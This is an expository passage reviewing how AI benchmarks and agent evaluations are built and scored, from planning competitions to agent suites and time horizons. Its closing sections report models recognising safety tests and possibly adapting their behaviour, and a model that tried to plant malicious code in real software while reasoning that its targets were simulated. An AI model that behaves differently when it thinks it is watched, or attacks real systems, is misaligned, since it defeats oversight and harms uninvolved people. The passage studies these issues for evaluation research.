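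Cohen (1995), in *Ecological Validity*, accepted part of Hanks's objection. Psychologists had faced the same criticism. Ulric Neisser, for example, had complained about experiments that flash an image for a fraction of a second, because people never see anything like that in ordinary life. Cohen agreed that carefully controlled experiments could be "utterly vacuous", but thought researchers could avoid this. Cohen thought the best protection was a real research question, because the results would then probably interest others with similar questions.

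That is good advice, but an interesting question can still have an answer that holds only in Tileworld. Whether Hanks's objection succeeds depends on the claim being made. If a strategy does best in a slow Tileworld and worst in a fast one, that refutes the claim that it is always best, however artificial the world is, but it doesn't show that a delivery robot should use a different strategy on busy days. The natural way to support that second claim would be to restore the missing features one at a time. If the advantage remains when gathering information takes time, and again when goals interfere with each other, there is some reason to expect it in a real building. If it disappears when a feature is restored, the result depended on leaving that feature out.

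### Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning

A planner's results at Munich airport at least concern a definite task. Construct validity is a much bigger problem for language-model benchmarks, which often have names such as "reasoning" or "safety", because people disagree about what these words mean.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how designers deal with this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dating from 2018 to 2024, for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models, and found 2,189. A language model discarded those that were clearly unsuitable, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, how the designers scored them and what the designers concluded.

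Most of the papers (78%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Sixty-one per cent treated the ability as a combination of several others. An agent's overall competence, for example, might include understanding what the user wants and producing output in the right format. A single score for such a combination doesn't show which part a model is bad at.

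The tasks often differed greatly from real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in ordinary language. About 41% used at least some invented tasks, and 28.5% used only invented tasks. One benchmark tested whether models understand other people's beliefs by asking about fictional conversations. An invented task may still isolate an ability better than a real one, as Langley argued about planning, but designers who use one need to show that it does.

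Only 53% of the papers gave some justification for believing that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. About 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, the most direct way to check whether results would hold outside the test. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so in most cases even the claim that one model beat another on the benchmark had weak support.

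Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show how a sound benchmark can still support too broad a claim. Its designers described it as a test of informal reasoning, but a model also has to understand the question and do the arithmetic to get an answer right. The designers gave their own model a calculator. Other people's models might not have one, and the scores would then differ for reasons unrelated to reasoning ability. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with a formula and having the scoring program calculate the result.

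Scores on GSM8K also fell significantly when researchers wrote new questions of the same kind, probably because models had seen the old questions or their answers in training. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but it is less clear what it shows about logical reasoning more broadly.

The choice of questions can subtly limit what a result shows. AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on AIME questions and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

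The paper ends with eight recommendations for designers:

1. Define the ability precisely, and measure its parts separately.
2. Check whether unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, affect the scores.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability, instead of whatever is easy to obtain.
4. If the tasks come from an older benchmark, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the two.
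5. Test whether models have already seen the questions, and keep some of them secret.
6. Report the uncertainty in the scores.
7. Study the mistakes that models make, to see whether they come from the ability in question or from something else.
8. Explain why the tasks and the scoring method are evidence of the ability.

The seventh is particularly useful because it can reveal a bad test even when the scores look reasonable. If most of the answers marked wrong on a reasoning benchmark are correct but in the wrong format, the benchmark partly measures formatting.

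The review left out benchmarks, some of them influential, that companies had released without publishing at one of the six conferences, and it covers nothing after 2024. The experts' judgements were also difficult. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so small differences between the percentages don't mean much. The figures also mostly describe what designers reported, and whether a benchmark has a written justification doesn't establish whether it is a good test.

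Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to follow every recommendation, because some conflict. Multiple-choice questions are easy for anyone to score, but models can sometimes guess the answer, and real users rarely give them a list of options. Free-form answers are closer to real use, but scoring them takes more money and effort. Bean and colleagues ask designers to discuss such compromises openly and explain each recommendation they skip, so users can judge whether the benchmark suits their purpose.

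## How the trade-offs appear in tests of language-model agents

Many of the planners in 2004 could handle little beyond STRIPS. A language model will attempt a problem in PDDL, English or a mixture of the two, so the input language is no longer the main barrier to taking part. The effort and money now go into building an environment in which an agent can act, running the agent there, and judging work that has no single right answer.

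### Language models on planning-competition problems

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. They generated 45 new problems for each domain, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. Some were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

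Each prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had no tools, so they had to write out the whole plan themselves, and a separate program checked it. Three conventional planners attempted the same instances, with 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory for each.

The table compares the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, with the best language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the last column, random strings replace all the names in the problem.

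| Domain (45 instances each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-5 was built specifically for planning. GPT-3.5 solved no instances, while GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as a widely used older planner.

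The order of the top two is less certain, because it depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, the planner would lead by 211 to 201. Gemini also solved four more Transport problems with scrambled names than with the originals, which suggests that a difference of a few problems can be luck.

Scrambling the names makes no difference to a conventional planner, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems with scrambled names and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. The wording is therefore part of the difficulty for these models.

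Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport even with scrambled names, but never the other four domains. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain most of its success, because its total fell by seven in both groups of four domains, but it might still have relied partly on what it had learned about familiar problems.

The models also needed far more computing power. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1, another model in the study, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. A research group that could easily have entered a planner in 2004 might not be able to run such a model itself.

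*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* presents its problems to models entirely in ordinary language. GPT-5 turned PDDL files into prose, and the researchers checked the prose by hand. The tested models never see the PDDL, which a program uses to check every action. This makes the input accessible and the scoring exact, but it works only if somebody can write down all the rules. The paper acknowledges that this design gives up realism in exchange.

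The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable problems when the model wrote a complete plan in advance, but at most 40% when it acted step by step. An agent acting step by step could also have read the description, made a full plan and carried it out, so the drop comes from how the agents behaved. They rarely checked the current situation before changing it, and one impossible action ended the attempt. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is well behind current models, so the percentages are probably out of date.

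### Three ways to build an agent test

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) divides an agent task into four parts: the instruction, the environment (the software and its starting data), a reference solution, and a checker that inspects the result. If these are written separately, they may be inconsistent about what the task requires. In one set of airline customer-service tasks, for example, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time because the checker accepted empty responses.

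Rana and Ivanov argue that designers struggle to combine realism, consistency between the four parts, and scale. Each main method of building a test sacrifices some of these.

One way to make a benchmark realistic is to collect tasks from real work. SWE-bench takes reports of bugs and other problems from open-source software projects, together with the changes developers made to fix them. The developers have already written tests that can be used to check an agent's solution. But this method only works for work that leaves a public record, which most office work doesn't.

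Another approach is to build a simulated environment and reuse it for many tasks. WebArena does this with websites and OSWorld with a desktop computer. Once the environment exists, adding a task takes fairly little work, but Rana and Ivanov say these tasks tend to be shorter and simpler than work inside a company. TheAgentCompany is more realistic because it simulates an entire company, but they say its 175 tasks took roughly 3,000 person-hours to build.

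The third way is to generate tasks automatically. Rana and Ivanov's system, Anchor, does this in four steps:

1. An expert describes a type of work, such as ordering stock for customers, including its rules and the cost to minimise.
2. An engineer helps to turn the description into a set of constraints that a solver can handle.
3. The system chooses quantities, prices and deadlines, and the solver looks for the cheapest solution. If it doesn't find one that it can prove is cheapest, the system discards the problem.
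4. The system produces the instruction, environment, reference solution and checker from the same solved problem.

Suppose two customers each order ten units of a product and the warehouse holds five, so the company has to buy 15 more. It can give the existing stock to either customer. If two suppliers offer the same price and delivery time, it can also buy from either. The checker accepts any final result that obeys the rules and costs no more than the minimum, so the agent doesn't have to match the reference solution.

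Rana and Ivanov used Anchor to make ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in real business software. The reference solution received full marks on every task, and an agent that did nothing always received zero.

The next table compares the labour behind three suites. Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks by hand for *WildClawBench*, such as turning a football match into a report with video clips of the goals. Their labour figure is based on a 40-hour week.

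| Suite | Tasks | Reported labour | Labour per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | About 3,000 hours | 17 hours |
| WildClawBench | 60 | Eight researchers for two weeks | 11 hours |
| ERP-Bench | 300 | 40 hours with experts | 8 minutes |

The last figure is not fully comparable because it excludes the work of building Anchor itself. The 300 tasks are variations on 29 patterns. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, used a similar approach to make 570 questions from 19 templates for the company Kamiwaza AI. Random values make it harder for a model to pass by memorising answers, but they don't necessarily add new kinds of problem. A suite's number of tasks can therefore greatly overstate its structural diversity.

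Consistency doesn't guarantee realism either. If the expert or the engineer gets a business rule wrong, all four parts of the task will contain the same error. The work must also have a numerical aim, such as total cost, which excludes much office work.

The solver also limits ERP-Bench to problems it could finish. Anchor rejected 457 candidate problems because the solver ran out of time. Pipesworld's deadline problems had the same limitation.

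### What it costs to run an agent

Running an agent can be cheap compared with building the test. Claude Opus 4.7, the highest scorer on WildClawBench, cost an average of $1.29 per task, or about $77 for the whole suite. The cheapest models cost about 11 cents per task. But the total rises with repeated attempts and more models. Rana and Ivanov ran 16,159 trials, each limited to one hour. They found that agents working through the screen, as a person would, cost several times as much as those sending commands directly to the software.

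The program that connects a model to its tools also affects the model's score. Ding and colleagues found that changing this program alone could shift the score by up to 18 percentage points. A company that uses a different program from the one in the test may therefore get quite different results from the same model.

WildClawBench also illustrates the conflict between making tasks realistic and choosing tasks that separate systems. After trials on several models, it kept a task only if two models' scores on it differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removes tasks that are too easy or too hard to separate models, but some of those tasks may be common in real work. Claude Opus 4.7's score of 62.2% is therefore not an estimate of how much real work it could do.

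### Broken tasks and wrong verdicts

An agent may fail a test because the test is flawed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents use websites, business software or a desktop computer. Two language models reviewed every recording. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including all those where the models disagreed.

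Of the 150 failures, 122 (81.3%) were genuine. In seven (4.7%), the task was broken. One of these tasks required a computer's battery level, but the simulated computer had no battery. In another 16 (10.7%), the agent had done the work correctly but the checker rejected it. The evidence was unclear in the remaining five.

The type of environment seemed to matter. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, and 5 of its 23 failures came from broken tasks, such as those that relied on search engines that no longer worked or pages that required visitors to prove they were human. WorkArena, which checks records in business software, had no wrong verdicts among 24. The live web is more realistic, but it changes without warning, so a task that was possible last year may not be possible now.

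Dong and colleagues propose controls for each stage of a benchmark:

| Stage | Proposed controls |
|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Have experts help define them, try a sample before release, and retire outdated ones |
| Setting up the environment | Fix and publish the software versions, and state what agents may look up |
| Scoring | Accept every solution the instruction allows, check every stated constraint, and compare the checker's verdicts with people's |
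| Reporting | Publish full recordings with screenshots, say why each failure occurred, and disclose hardware, prices and dates |

Publishing the screenshots is particularly important. Without them, one reviewing model found eight wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten.

These percentages are rough because the samples from each benchmark were small and the reviewers differed in their judgments. On the 104 recordings they all reviewed, the share of verdicts each reviewer considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Dong and colleagues also looked only at failures, so they couldn't measure how often agents passed without doing the work.

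Realistic environments increase the risk that an agent will pass a test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. An agent with internet access might find a published answer, and one with access to files might find the program that checks its work. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that the more an agent can see and change, the more carefully designers need to verify that its score reflects the intended ability.

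### Whether passing the tests is enough

Automatic scoring leaves out some of what the application requires. The people who maintain a software project may reject a change that passes the tests if its code is hard to read or if it lacks adequate documentation or new tests.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to use.

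Four of those 15 had passed the tests. The researchers estimated that these four would need an average of 26 minutes of further work, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that people had taken to do the tasks. The agent had therefore done some useful work, though a maintainer could not have accepted it as it was.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR measured the models against that figure instead of 100%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

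Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions than on test results. Some of the rejected changes only had poor style, but others didn't fix the original problem or broke something else in the program.

Much of this result arises because the tests ignore style and documentation, so a change can pass and still be unacceptable. If the tests differed from practice only in this way, every change that failed them would also be unacceptable. METR checked a small sample of failed changes, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution for only one task.

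Tests may also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI points out, developers write them to check one particular change. The computer-use audit similarly found work that had been wrongly rejected. An automatic score can therefore be too high for one agent and too low for another, so no fixed correction would work for both.

The models had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR found weak evidence that scores from maintainers were improving more slowly than scores from tests, but the difference was no longer significant when it counted only the models that had been the best at their release.

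### Suites built from paid work

Two suites from 2025 cover a much wider range of work and use people to judge the results. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work professionals had done in their jobs. Other professionals compare a model's output with a person's, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game design. Its reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

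The first results from GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, from autumn 2025, are too old to describe current systems, but they show how much scores can depend on the work chosen and the standard applied. On GDPval, reviewers rated the best model's output as good as or better than the professional's in nearly half of the comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Those freelance projects were generally much longer than GDPval's tasks, and an agent had to deliver everything the client had asked for. Either figure alone could easily mislead a reader about how much paid work AI could do at the time.

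Both suites are expensive to score because an expert has to judge each new result. The company Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which a language model grades the results. This makes it practical to test many more models, but METR suspects that GDPval-AA scores, like those on SWE-bench Verified, could lead people to overestimate how useful agents are in practice.

### Why long tasks are harder to measure

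As agents improve, designers need longer tasks to find out where the agents fail. METR summarises the results of such tests as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

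Long tasks are expensive to prepare, partly because people have to attempt them as well as AI agents. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. A single human attempt at each of those 31 tasks would take at least 248 hours in total.

When a suite has too few hard tasks, its results depend more on the method of analysis. METR (2026) found in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, but had less effect on its estimates for older models.

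The time a person needs for a task is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the systems. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters mainly for comparisons with older models, because the best current ones are far beyond that range.

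Some important work is hard to score, whatever the length of the task. METR's November tests included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find progress on hard-to-score tasks, so these results aren't evidence that models have stopped improving at them. But a suite that includes only tasks with checkable answers may overstate what agents can do.

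### Models that recognise a test

In safety tests, realism also matters because a language model, unlike a conventional planner, can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently as a result. For example, if a model passes up an opportunity to steal a customer's password only because it suspects a test, the result doesn't show what it would do with a real customer.

AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect when they are being tested. It advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a scenario is a test. Simplifying a scenario could therefore invalidate a safety test, even if the same change would do little harm in a test of ability.

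The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and said that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

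The 96% figure doesn't by itself show that the model behaved differently. A model may consider that something is a test without being convinced of it, and even if convinced, it could still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, because if it does so nearly as often there, its suspicion alone gives little reason to expect different behaviour.

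Anthropic also used a measure closer to behaviour. It examined the model's internal activity during automated safety tests, and a judge scored how strongly any awareness of being tested was connected to what the model did. The judge linked this awareness to a particular choice or action in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed. This is a fair criticism, because the effect could be large or small, and could make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A more direct approach would be to run the same scenario in an obviously artificial version and a convincing one. If the model misbehaved in 2% of the artificial runs and 10% of the convincing ones, the artificial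 test would be understating the risk.

Models that believe they are being tested don't always behave better. In July 2026, during the Institute's cybersecurity tests, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

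Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, evaluators could ignore an attack because of the model's poor justification for it. The incident also shows a danger in making tests more realistic. An environment connected to real systems is more convincing than a simulated one, but a model that misbehaves there can harm people outside the test.
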